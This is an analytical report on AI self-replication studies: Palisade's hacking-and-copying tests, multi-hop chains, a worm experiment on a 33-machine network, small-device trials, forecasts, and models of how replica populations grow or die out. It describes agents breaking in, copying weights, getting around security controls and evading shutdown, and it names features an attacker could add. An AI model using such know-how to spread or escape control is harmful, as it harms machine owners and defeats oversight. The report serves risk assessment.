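Air and colleagues write that failures after the second agent had started came mostly from an overfull context window or a transfer that timed out, "rather than capability limits". This distinction is doubtful, because an agent that loses track of a long job has failed at something replication requires. They are right, though, that a developer could probably fix such problems with a better harness, without waiting for a better model.

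Qwen models differed in how reliably they managed the handover. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B started its second agent in 10 of 25 cases, while Qwen3.6-27B did so in 27 of 28. The 27B model failed mostly at other steps, with 20 runs ending before it had a login and 11 when it tried to start the server. Its overall success rate was still 33%, higher than that of a model more than four times its size. If the larger model had managed the handover as reliably, with its success rates at other steps unchanged, it would have reached about 37%. The two models used different harnesses, so the difference may have little to do with the models themselves.

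The researchers stress that Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 at 33% while running on a single GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. That is impressive for a small model, but the two models had different tasks. GPT-5.4 didn't have to manage a handover, but it had to install a much larger model than Qwen3.6-27B did. The table is therefore more useful for tracking progress within each company's series than for ranking models from different companies.

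### Refusals and small samples

All these percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Among the closed models, this matters most for GPT-5.4, which refused 46 of its 82 runs. Counting refusals as failures lowers its score from 33% to 15%. Opus 4.6 refused 4 of 40 runs, so its score falls only from 81% to 73%.

Users can train away the refusals of an open-weight model but not those of a closed one, so 15% is the more realistic figure for these prompts with GPT-5.4 as customers get it. That figure isn't fixed, because when the researchers varied the wording of the instruction, refusals depended partly on how it described the exercise. The runs that remain once refusals are excluded may not be typical of the rest.

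Most models also had fewer than 50 usable runs. The 95% intervals, again by Wilson's method, are wide:

| Model | Working replicas | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 1.5% to 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 8% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 65% to 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 20% to 50% |

The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 could be chance, but the rise to Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be. Opus 4 was clearly worse than Opus 4.5 at the milestone of moving the weights, with an interval of 12% to 38% compared with 72% to 94%, though the final scores can't establish that it was worse overall. The intervals cover only chance variation between repeated runs against this one target, and a different target could give very different rates.

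### From the first hop to the third

To test chain replication, the researchers saved the state of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had set up a working replica. They then started that replica as the attacker against a new machine with a different weakness, and repeated the process for a third hop.

| Hop | Runs without refusal | Full control | Second agent started | Weights on target | Replica answers | Replica answers, counting refusals |
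|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 64% | 32% | 19% | 19% | 7% |
| 2 | 114 | 94% | 50% | 19% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 94 | 96% | 31% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

The success rate fell from 19% to 9% to 6% over the three hops, and the whole decline came after the weights had reached the next machine. All 9 runs that moved the weights at the first hop ended in a working replica, but only 10 of 22 did at the second and 6 of 16 at the third. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that each generation was less capable, because the weights were the same at every hop. The replicas also broke in more often than the original had and moved the weights about as often.

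The decline has several possible explanations. A replica runs from files and settings that another agent left behind, which may be harder to reproduce than a setup made by the researchers. The targets differed from hop to hop. In chain runs, the last milestone also included launching the next agent, which may have made success harder. Some of the decline could also be chance, since the intervals for the second and third hops (5% to 15% and 3% to 13%) largely overlap.

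Counting refusals changes how the hops rank by success. The model never refused at the second hop but refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third, so the second hop was the most successful when refusals were counted. The researchers attribute the third-hop refusals to the target's name, which appeared in the instruction, and added an alternative target for that reason.

These rates come from hops that the researchers started one at a time, so they are not enough on their own to predict how fast a population of replicas would grow. In a separate variant, the second agent had to launch the next attacker on the replica itself. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did this in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 1 of 16, or 6% each. Air and colleagues call this close to the ordinary first-hop rates of 19% and 13%, but that is hard to judge from three successes in total.

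The run from Canada to India used neither containers nor restarts. Qwen3.6-27B completed its three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop. The researchers had configured each machine so that the target's name in the instruction led to the next machine, so no replica had to look for a victim. The run is good evidence that an unattended chain is possible, but the researchers report no success rate, so it isn't evidence that such a chain is reliable. If the model succeeded at each hop as often as it did against the first target, it would complete three in a row about once in 27 attempts.

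### How easy the targets were

The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their test. The targets had no intrusion detection, no limit on repeated attempts and none of the other protections a company would normally install. Each target also stored a login for the whole machine in a place where an intruder could read it. On a real system, an attacker who broke into the website would usually need further steps to reach the machine it runs on. The agents did not have to search for targets, and every target already had suitable GPUs and enough disk space.

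Other limitations may make the rates too low. The researchers did not tune the harness or the instructions for any particular open-weight model, and they did not train any model to replicate. Someone who wanted a replicating agent would presumably do both.

Because the targets are so easy, the closed models all gained full control in at least 91% of their runs, and the first half of the test hardly distinguishes between them. The 81% for Opus 4.6 mainly measures how well it installs a model on a machine it can easily enter. On a well-defended machine, the break-in might again become the bottleneck, and the same model's final score could be close to zero. Air and colleagues say their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in.

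### Full-chain tests since May 2026

A month later, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) reported a test on a more varied network. They built an agent around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU and released it in an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. The machines had weaknesses common in real company networks. In 15 seven-day runs with no human help, the agent gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to an average of 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent was seven generations.

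The agent therefore placed a copy on nearly nine out of ten machines it controlled. In the Palisade test, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a replica in only 9 of the 30 first-hop runs in which it had full control. One reason for the difference is that the figure of 20.4 includes devices that were not full replicas. Machines with a GPU received the model, while weaker devices ran only the surrounding software and sent requests to a model on a captured GPU machine.

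The harness was probably also important. The Palisade team used general-purpose harnesses, but Guan and colleagues built one for the task. It divided the work into phases, kept discoveries in a separate memory and supplied technical knowledge that a small model lacks. They argue that small models could already reason well enough and did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked information. Their agent also had a week to retry after failures. Their results fit the Palisade finding that many runs failed because of lost context or a missed handover, which better software can address.

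The agent also used published security notices to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended. This is some evidence of the adaptation that would set such an agent apart from an ordinary worm, although the researchers had placed those weaknesses in the network.

The October test by Zhou and Freeman had a higher success rate but fewer trials. They report that GLM-5.2 "and stronger models" could complete the chain in a simplified setting from which they had removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), adds that GLM-5.2 was spreading a separate model with 8 billion parameters, not its own weights. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. That result is compatible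 with a true success rate between 38% and 96%, and it is not self-replication, because the agent and the copies were different models.

In that study, the success rate for getting a model to run rose from 45% to as much as 84% when each generation passed its debugging notes to the next, according to 华尔街见闻. The later hops in the Palisade chain did worse at this same step, so a replica that inherits its predecessor's notes might do better than the one before it.

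### The newest models

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are no longer the strongest models, and their successors are better at both halves of the task, hacking and installing software. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and can install and troubleshoot software by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published the same month, describes the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had released. METR (2026) then judged the next version, Mythos 5.2, substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. Whether a replica answers is easy to verify, so it would be surprising if these models did worse than Opus 4.6 on the Palisade test.

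Apparently, no one has published a success rate for these models that could be compared with Palisade's. The companies' main assessments cover other abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) organizes its assessment of dangerous capabilities around biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and METR examined Mythos 5.2 under an agreement about automated AI research. The companies may well have tested replication too, but it is not among the main results.

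Outsiders would have trouble filling the gap. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, has safeguards that block many hacking tasks. Anthropic gives Mythos, which is less restricted, only to vetted users. If Palisade repeated its experiment on Fable, it would mostly measure how well the safeguards work. A tester would need Anthropic's permission to use Mythos to find out what the model itself can do.

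## Predicting full replication from partial success

When nobody has published a full-chain result for a model, people have to predict it from the steps the model can do. Zhou and Freeman made the most specific such prediction in October 2026. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but not combine them reliably, while a larger model, GLM-5.2, completed the chain in their tests. Zhou and Freeman expected models of the smaller size to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of the year. They argue that a small replicating model would be hard to shut down because it could spread over household devices and would have no central point to switch off.

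### Different models in different experiments

In the hardware experiment, an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on 8 of 9 types of device. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a security firm's summary of the study. The experiment tested a single step, and an agent can succeed on nearly every type of device while failing more than half of its attempts. This agent's setups succeeded only about 45% of the time before notes from earlier generations helped raise the rate to 84%. At 45%, an agent with five independent attempts gets a model running at least once 95% of the time.

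Zhou and Freeman also gave the agent an adviser, Claude Opus 4.8, which is far more capable than a model with 9 billion parameters. Red Code reports that this made no measurable difference. Since the notes did help, this suggests that the agent mostly lacked facts about particular devices. The agent may also have asked for advice at the wrong moments or not followed it.

The television boxes were a test of hardware. Zhou and Freeman ran Gemma4-26B-A4B on 15 of them at 0.39 tokens per second, a token being a word or part of one. At that speed, about 1,400 tokens an hour, an agent that writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each command would take over 20 minutes per command. The researchers bought and networked the boxes themselves, so no agent had to obtain them, as described by Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. Red Code estimates that preparing devices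 to run a model would take 28 to 51 hours with the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma.

Only the third experiment tested copying from device to device. It used eight cloud machines behind a firewall, each running software that imitates an Android device. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, and The Dispute Index notes that no other open-weight model in the study completed the full copying cycle. Zhou and Freeman treat this success rate as an upper bound for real devices, since the imitation ones accepted commands without a login. GLM-5.2 itself was too large for the imitation devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server.

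The kind of replicator Zhou and Freeman warn about would have to direct its own spread while running on the devices it had spread to. GLM-5.2 directed the spread while running on other machines, and Gemma, which did run on cheap devices, did not have to spread. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge, in a sentence that Saxton quotes, that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

### From one device to eight

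The setup rates help explain how a small model can be good at the individual steps and still fail to complete the full chain. An agent needs seven successful setups to get from one device to eight. If it had one attempt at each, and setup were the only obstacle, it would reach all eight with probability p⁷, where p is the success rate of a single setup.

| Success per setup | Chance of reaching all eight |
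|---|---|
| 45% (Qwen3.5-9B, early generations) | 0.4% |
| 84% (Qwen3.5-9B, later generations) | 30% |
| 87% | 38% |
| 97% | 81% |

GLM-5.2's four successes in five trials correspond to a success rate of about 97% per setup. But five trials are very few, and the lower end of the 95% interval, 38%, would require only 87% per setup. On this simple model, the small agent with its notes was already close to that lower rate. Retries would raise all these chances. The model also assumes that setups on the imitation devices were as hard as those in the hardware experiment, and it leaves out finding the next device and passing on the instructions, steps at which the small models may have failed.

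### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's capability level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The Dispute Index reports that they call this a rough estimate. Small replicators "may be possible soon after", which puts them in 2027 or later. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) instead gave the end of the year as the time when small models might be able to replicate, and left out the condition about their rate of improvement.

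In its simplest form, a forecast like this one is

T = (c* − c₀) / g,

where c₀ is the capability of the best small model today, c* is the level that replication requires, g is the improvement per year, and T is the number of years left. It also requires that the measure of capability, whatever it is, goes up and down with the ability to replicate. Each of these can be wrong.

The rate g may be too low. METR found that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If small models' improvement sped up as much, the remaining time would halve. But METR studied one company's strongest models, and Mowshowitz reports that METR attributes most of the speedup to AI help with the company's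 research. Developers of small open-weight models may not benefit as much from such help.

The required level c* is harder to determine, and the estimate could be too high or too low. GLM-5.2 completed the chain, so its level was enough for this test, but a somewhat weaker model might also have succeeded. The true requirement lies between GLM-5.2 and the best model that failed, which would bring the date forward. Real devices would require more than the test did, which would push the date back. Matching GLM-5.2 is also hard for a small model. *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had reached second place in a global ranking in June 2026, so the forecast implies that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will catch up in about half a year with a model that was then near the top.

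The assumption that general capability tracks replication is the weakest part. The Fudan team's trials of March 2025 give it some support. Replication had a correlation of 0.69 with a general benchmark, so the benchmark accounted for about half of the variation (0.69² is 0.48). But the sample ranged from very weak models to fairly strong ones, and the benchmark would probably account for less among models of similar strength. In the Palisade tests, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters succeeded more often than one with 122 billion. The failed adviser experiment is also evidence against the assumption, because help from Opus 4.8 should have made some difference if the small agent had lacked general ability.

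So a small model could match GLM-5.2 on an index and still fail to complete the full chain. It could also complete the chain well before it matched GLM-5.2, if someone gave it good notes. Guan and colleagues' harness gave their agent much the same kind of help.

### Small models by December

By early December 2026, apparently nobody had published a successful run of the eight-device test by a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer. The forecast's deadline was still a few weeks away.

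However, a small model had succeeded on a different full chain five months before Zhou and Freeman published. In the Palisade tests of May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B, which is under Zhou and Freeman's limit of 30 billion parameters, replicated itself in 33% of its runs. This doesn't contradict Zhou and Freeman, who wrote only that small models make mistakes end to end, and Red Code does not list this model among those they tested. The Palisade machines had suitable GPUs, and a run succeeded if it produced one working replica, whereas the eight-device test required seven successful setups on devices poorly suited to running a model.

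Whether small models can already replicate therefore depends on the target hardware. At least one could replicate onto servers with GPUs by May. But the forecast is about household devices, where a model of 30 billion parameters isn't small. Saxton tried models on a cheap single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as one of Anthropic's television boxes. A 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 would have needed about 3.6 gigabytes, but the board had only 3 free.

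The 1-billion-parameter version fit easily and wrote about 13 tokens per second, over 30 times as fast as the 15 linked boxes. But it was not very reliable, passing six of eight checks that were all much simpler than any step of replication. Saxton gave it a list of three devices it could control and told it to refuse any other request. When asked to switch on a garage light, which was not on the list, it produced a correctly formed command to turn it on. This was one evening's test of an older model with six prompts, so it is weak evidence about the best small models of late 2026. It does illustrate that a model small enough for one such device makes basic mistakes, while one that might manage the chain has to be divided among many.

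A model divided among several boxes can fail if any one of them is unavailable, a problem that the eight-device test left out. If each of 15 boxes is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available 86% of the time. At 95% each, the figure is 46%. Unless the software can replace a missing box, a household that unplugs its television could stop the model in the middle of a step.

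### Kurtzer, Shwartz-Ziv and The Register

According to The Dispute Index, Gregory Kurtzer argued on X that the study did not demonstrate self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had arranged the conditions so the test would work. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology site The Register raised similar objections.

Kurtzer is right that there was no self-replication, since GLM-5.2 was spreading a different model. Zhou and Freeman's statement that GLM-5.2 and stronger models are "capable of end to end replication" in simplified evaluations is therefore too loose. GLM-5.2 showed that it can direct the copying of a model across a network, which is most of the skill, but it did not itself have to run on the machines it reached.

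He is also right that there was no hacking, and Zhou and Freeman concede this when they call their result an upper bound. They point to earlier work in which agents did break into machines and copy weights. That gives them some reason to leave the break-in out of a test of setup skills, but the two steps still need to be tested together. If an agent could get into only one in ten devices that require a login, its progress through a real network would be very different from the result on the eight open ones. Some cheap devices do reach customers with little or no protection, so the open devices in the test have some basis in reality. The strength of the warning depends a great deal on how many such devices exist and how many could hold part of a model.

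The objection about agency is much weaker, because the forecast is about capability, and a criminal who wanted a replicating agent would also tell it to spread.

Most of the open-weight models failed even though the setup was engineered for success. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model isn't ready for a hard one. These failures therefore support the critics' view that small models are some way from replicating on real devices, and they support it more strongly than GLM-5.2's success supports the opposite view.

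The Register accused Anthropic in a headline of conjuring a threat that doesn't exist yet. Zhou and Freeman agree that the threat doesn't exist yet, but they disagree with The Register about whether a rough extrapolation from simplified tests justifies a public warning. It probably does justify securing cheap devices, which would be worthwhile even if no AI system ever replicated. Their other advice, as ABC News quotes it, is to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". Their experiments support this much less, since nobody tried to remove the copies. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, drew a milder lesson, calling the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

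### Step tests as a predictor

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked success on single steps for longer. On its replication tests, the success rate of leading models rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI does not claim that a model that passed every component task could replicate from end to end, and none of the seven leading models in its benchmark results could yet complete them all.

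A rough calculation shows how long success on the full chain might lag behind success on the steps. Suppose a model's log-odds of success at each step, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise at a steady rate. Going from 5% to 60% in two years is a rise of about 3.35, or 1.7 per year. For a chain of n equally hard, independent steps to succeed half the time, each step has to succeed with probability 0.5^(1/n). The time needed to reach that level from 60% is as follows.

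| Steps in the chain | Success needed per step | Time after reaching 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 9 months |
| 8 | 92% | 14 months |
| 20 | 97% | 21 months |

The lag grows slowly with the number of steps. A chain of 20 steps falls only about a year behind a chain of 4, so an evaluator doesn't need to know exactly how many steps replication has. The starting success rate matters more. If the 60% was measured allowing ten attempts per task, as RepliBench's published scores were, the success rate per attempt was lower and the lag is longer.

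For eight steps, the calculation predicts that models would reach a 50% success rate on the full chain between early 2026 and early 2027, depending on when in 2025 they reached 60%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of its Palisade runs, so models reached 50% at the early end of that range or slightly before it. This is partly because the Palisade chain was easier than the institute's list of components, as it did not require an agent to pass identity checks or buy computing power. The institute's step tests were therefore a fairly good guide to the timing of success on an easy chain. There is no full-chain result to compare them with for a chain that includes everything the institute tests.

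The single-step tests were even better at predicting where agents would fail. In the institute's results, leading models had struggled to install themselves on new machines, and most of Opus 4's and GPT-5's failures in the Palisade tests came at that step.

One of the institute's tasks, Recursive Replication, is close to a full chain. An agent has to copy itself and deploy the copies across a network of machines, and the copies then have to do the same. Success on this task should predict chain replication better than an average over 20 task families, because a failure to pass on the setup or the instructions would lower the score.

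### Task length as a predictor

To measure progress, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length h at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Its estimates of h were under two hours for Opus 4, over two hours for GPT-5, about five hours for Opus 4.5 and more than ten for Opus 4.6. The three Claude models rank in the same order by h as by Palisade score. GPT-5 looks out of place because it never produced a replica, but it got the weights onto the target more often than Opus 4, as one would expect from its longer task length.

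Task length did much worse at predicting the success rates themselves. On METR's tasks, the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is about a fifth of h. A curve with that slope has the form

odds of success = (h / t)^0.86,

where t is the time a person would need for the task. Opus 4.5 completed the Palisade chain in 16% of runs, which by this formula would make the chain a task of more than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 completed it in 81%, which would make it a task of two or three hours. Yet the chain was the same for both models.

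The prediction was probably off because METR's curve rises too gently. The curve averages over many different tasks, and a slightly better model gains only a few of them at a time. A single chain, however, can have one step that stops nearly every run. For Opus 4.5, that step was getting the new server to respond, and once Opus 4.6 could do it, the success rate rose about fivefold. A curve fitted to many tasks can't predict a jump like this, so someone who used it in November 2025 would have expected a much smaller improvement by February.

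Extrapolating the historical rate would also have given too low an estimate. If h had doubled every seven months from Opus 4's level in May 2025, it would have reached three or four hours by February 2026, less than half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. Zhou and Freeman's forecast for small models depends on the same kind of assumption, so if it is wrong in a similar way, small models will arrive sooner than they expect.

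METR's measure is near its upper limit for the strongest models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview able to work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what its tasks can measure. Task length may be more useful for small models, which are still within the measurable range. A small model with an h of about five hours would be roughly where Opus 4.5 was in November 2025, when it completed one run in six. The next release completed four in five.

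## From one copy to a lasting population

A system that completes the chain in four attempts out of five can make a copy, but the copy matters little if someone soon deletes it. A population lasts only if new replicas appear at least as fast as people remove old ones. This was the third premise of the argument that replication brings a new kind of harm, and it sets a sharp threshold, the same one that determines whether a disease spreads.

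### The break-even point

Suppose a replica makes n attempts to copy itself before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. Its reproduction number is then

R = np.

The population dies out if R is below 1, because each generation is smaller on average than the one before, and it can grow if R is above 1. Small differences around 1 have large effects. A hundred replicas have about 8 descendants in the fiftieth generation if R is 0.95, and about 1,150 if R is 1.05.

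If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a copy must make 1/p attempts to produce one new copy on average. The table shows this number for three success rates from the Palisade tests, and how long the attempts would take at 30 to 60 minutes each.

| Success per attempt | Attempts for R = 1 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (Claude Opus 4) | 17 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | 5 | 2.6 to 5.3 hours |
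| 81% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1.2 | 37 to 74 minutes |

At 81%, defenders would have to remove the average replica within about an hour to stop the growth. But the Opus agents were installing Qwen's weights, and R depends on what the replicas can do rather than on what the agents that installed them could do. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did copy itself, and its replicas succeeded in 9% of runs at the second hop and 6% at the third, so the break-even is 11 attempts at the second hop and 16 at the third. The third-hop figure rises to 70 if refusals count as failed attempts.

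The same problem affects the most alarming number from this work. In a public simulator built by Palisade, Opus produced 13,000 replicas within twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The result is almost the same if every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes, 81% of attempts succeed and nobody removes any copies, since 1.81^16 is about 13,300. With Qwen's 19%, the same calculation gives 16. Palisade calls its figure an upper limit because the simulator has an unlimited supply of targets. The figure also depends on every copy being as capable as Opus 4.6, which would mean copying Opus's own weights.

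However, a low success rate may be more worrying than it appears in the simulator. If a replica lasted ten days, the median time that Air and colleagues cite for detecting an intruder, it could make 240 to 480 attempts, so a success rate of only 0.2% to 0.4% would bring R above 1. An agent that succeeds 0.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of failing every run in a test of 50, yet its R would be between 1.2 and 2.4. This assumes that it never runs short of targets, which is a large assumption.

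### The same agent in different surroundings

Neither n nor p is a property of the model alone. The success rate depends on how well people protect their machines, and the number of attempts depends on how fast the hardware is and how soon someone notices. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, express this as a condition for growth. A population of agents working independently grows if

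κq > μ,

where q is the chance that one agent's attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of new agents per success, and μ is the share of existing agents lost in the time an attempt takes. If each success adds one agent and q is 19%, the population grows where fewer than 19% of the agents disappear during each attempt and shrinks where more do. The same agent, with the same benchmark score, could spread through a neglected network and die out on a well-watched one.

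A benchmark score therefore cannot establish that a system has crossed this threshold. An evaluator could estimate R for a particular system on a particular kind of network, but the estimate would change whenever the defenses changed. R is an awkward trigger for a company's policy because the company controls only the model.

R also changes as a population grows, because more and more of the suitable machines already hold a replica. If the population occupies a share x of them and replicas try machines at random, only a share 1 − x of their attempts find a free one. Growth stops when R(1 − x) = 1, so

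x = 1 − 1/R,

where R is the value at the start. With a starting R of 1.5, the population would level off at a third of the suitable machines, and with an R of 5 at 80%. This holds only if a replica can return to a machine after its owner has cleaned it. If owners also fix the weakness, the supply of machines shrinks and the population eventually dies out.

### Dying out by chance

Even when R is above 1, a population can die out early, because the first few replicas may all disappear before they have copied themselves. Let q now stand for the probability that the line descending from one replica eventually ends. If the replica makes k copies, its line ends only if all k of their lines end, which has probability q^k. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, averaging over k gives

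q = e^(R(q − 1)).

When R is 1 or less, the only solution between 0 and 1 is q = 1, so extinction is certain. When R is above 1, the chance of extinction is the smaller solution.

The Poisson distribution suits replicas that all last about equally long and make many attempts to copy themselves, each with a low chance of success. If removal is equally likely at every moment, some replicas disappear almost immediately while others survive for a long time and make many copies. This raises the chance of extinction to 1/R.

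| R | Extinction, Poisson | Extinction, removal equally likely at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 82% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | 33% |

Spread among AI agents may well be uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulations in which harmful text passed from one agent's memory to another's, though no models copied themselves. Among agents infected early enough to pass the text on, 43% never did, and the most infectious 20% caused 62% of further infections.

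Chance extinction protects much more against an accident than against an attack. If a single replica escapes by accident with an R of 1.5, its line has a 42% chance of dying out, on the Poisson assumption. If an attacker releases five at once, the chance that all five lines die out is about 1%.

*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) applies the same mathematics to agents that must ask permission before starting new ones. In its simulations, each agent made eight requests. When the system approved an average of 0.9 new agents per agent, no population reached 100,000. At an average of 1.1, 21% of populations did, even though the system still refused about 86% of requests. An approval system can therefore refuse most requests and still fail to prevent large populations, whereas a fixed limit on the total number of agents works whatever R is.

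### Seven days on an isolated network

Guan and colleagues, from the University of Toronto and other institutions, came closest to observing a population. In their week-long runs, the agent reached an average of 20.4 of 33 machines. The runs averaged 5.1 generations, and two reached seven.

The agent identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts but gained elevated access in only 44%, mostly because the code it wrote was faulty. Once it had access, it launched a copy of itself 88% of the time. Multiplying 44% by 88% gives a success rate of about 39% per attempt, so a replica would break even, producing one copy on average, in under three attempts. Replicas could also return to machines where others had failed, and nobody was removing them, so they could make as many attempts as time allowed in a week.

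The final totals can't be used to calculate R, because every copy has exactly one parent. Any outbreak that starts with one agent therefore ends with an average just below 1 copy per agent, however fast it spread. Here, 20.4 copies among 21.4 agents, including the first, comes to 0.95 copies per agent.

The change in the number of copies during the runs is more informative. It grew at a roughly constant pace, then more slowly as fewer machines remained, most of them difficult ones. With a steady R above 1 and plenty of targets, growth would have sped up. The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* followed a similar course, with R falling below 1 as fewer uninfected agents remained. A network of 33 machines runs short of targets too early to show whether growth would speed up on a larger one.

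The spread was also slow. Reaching half the network took about five days because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. By contrast, the Slammer worm infected most of its victims within about ten minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double in number. A slow replicator makes fewer attempts before someone finds it, so faster hardware would raise R even if the model stayed the same.

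Only 5 of the 33 machines served as GPU machines, where the agent would run the model used by its copies on weaker devices. If one of the five stopped working, the copies' requests would go to another.

In the seven-day runs, however, the model ran on a shared pool of the researchers' own GPUs, because they did not have enough GPUs to equip several networks at once. Each copy therefore consisted only of the harness. The researchers tested copying the model separately on machines with real GPUs, where the agent installed the model and launched a working replica in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). No run combined copying the weights with a week of spreading. The researchers acknowledge that the shared pool may also have sped up the spread, since a single captured GPU could have become a bottleneck.

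Guan and colleagues deliberately left out several features to make their agent less useful to criminals. The agent did not hide its traces, encrypt its communications or disguise its use of the hardware, and it had no special means of staying on a machine. It did not use any passwords for commercial AI services it might have found. A real attacker could add all of these features, which would raise R. Even without them, the agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get around a machine's security controls without being told to.

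Other parts of the design made spreading easier. Every machine had at least one weakness, none had active defenses, and all could reach one another. The researchers call such an open network a worst case. These runs cannot show whether the missing concealment or the missing defenses would matter more.

### Strength in numbers

The replicas in the Toronto test cooperated by reserving targets, so that no two would attack the same machine, and by sharing the passwords they found. If cooperation raises the success rate, a large population might grow even if a small one could not.

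Crawley and Tanaka built a model of this effect. They assume that N cooperating agents succeed with probability

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of N₀ agents and β measures how much cooperation helps. The population grows only if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. In one of their examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035, so that each doubling of the group removes about 2.4% of the remaining failures. A population of fewer than about 463 agents would then shrink, and a larger one would grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the biologist who found in 1932 that goldfish in harmful water survived longer in groups than alone.

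If the model is right, a developer that tests 16 agents and sees no growth has learned little about 1,000 of the same agents. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published multi-agent results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of at most 16.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that when a joint attempt succeeds, every member of the group can add new agents. This could be true if the agents find a flaw that many machines share. But if a success opened up only one machine, a large group would gain no more from it than a small one, while its losses would still grow with its size. The model also assumes that targets never run out and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka call it a toy model and say it doesn't establish whether any current population is near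 such a threshold. The result is a good reason to test larger groups, though not yet to expect a sudden takeoff.

### Rogue replication and the cost of computing

A population of AI agents could also grow without breaking into anything if the agents earned money and spent it on computing power for more copies, which would then earn more. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described this loop in 2023, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*.

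METR gave the danger a name in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). It treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, as Air and colleagues summarize it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes rogue replication as a sequence that starts with one agent or a few:

1. The agents become able to copy themselves.
2. They secure computing power for the copies.
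3. They evade attempts to shut them down.
4. The population sustains itself after the original task has ended, without anyone's authorization.

Companies can guard against this by limiting the number of agents and their total spending. These limits work while the agents run on the company's own accounts, but they have no effect on agents running elsewhere.

Agents that rent their computers can be removed by running out of money as well as by an administrator. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states that an agent that funds itself has to earn at least what it costs to run. The paper cites a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The single GPU on which Qwen3.6-27B replicated itself rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. The blogging agent's earnings would have covered that rent at the lowest price but not at most others. The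 two larger GPUs that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs cost $840 to $1,344 a week.

An agent that breaks even can keep itself running, but it needs a surplus to pay for a copy, and the copy then has to find its own income. A thousand agents all publishing blog posts would compete for the same readers, so income per agent would probably fall as the population grew. Total income therefore limits the size of the population. For example, $100 million a year would rent between 5,700 and 11,400 of the cheaper GPUs around the clock. An agent skilled at fraud might earn far more than one that blogs, but it would also give banks and the police a reason to look for it.

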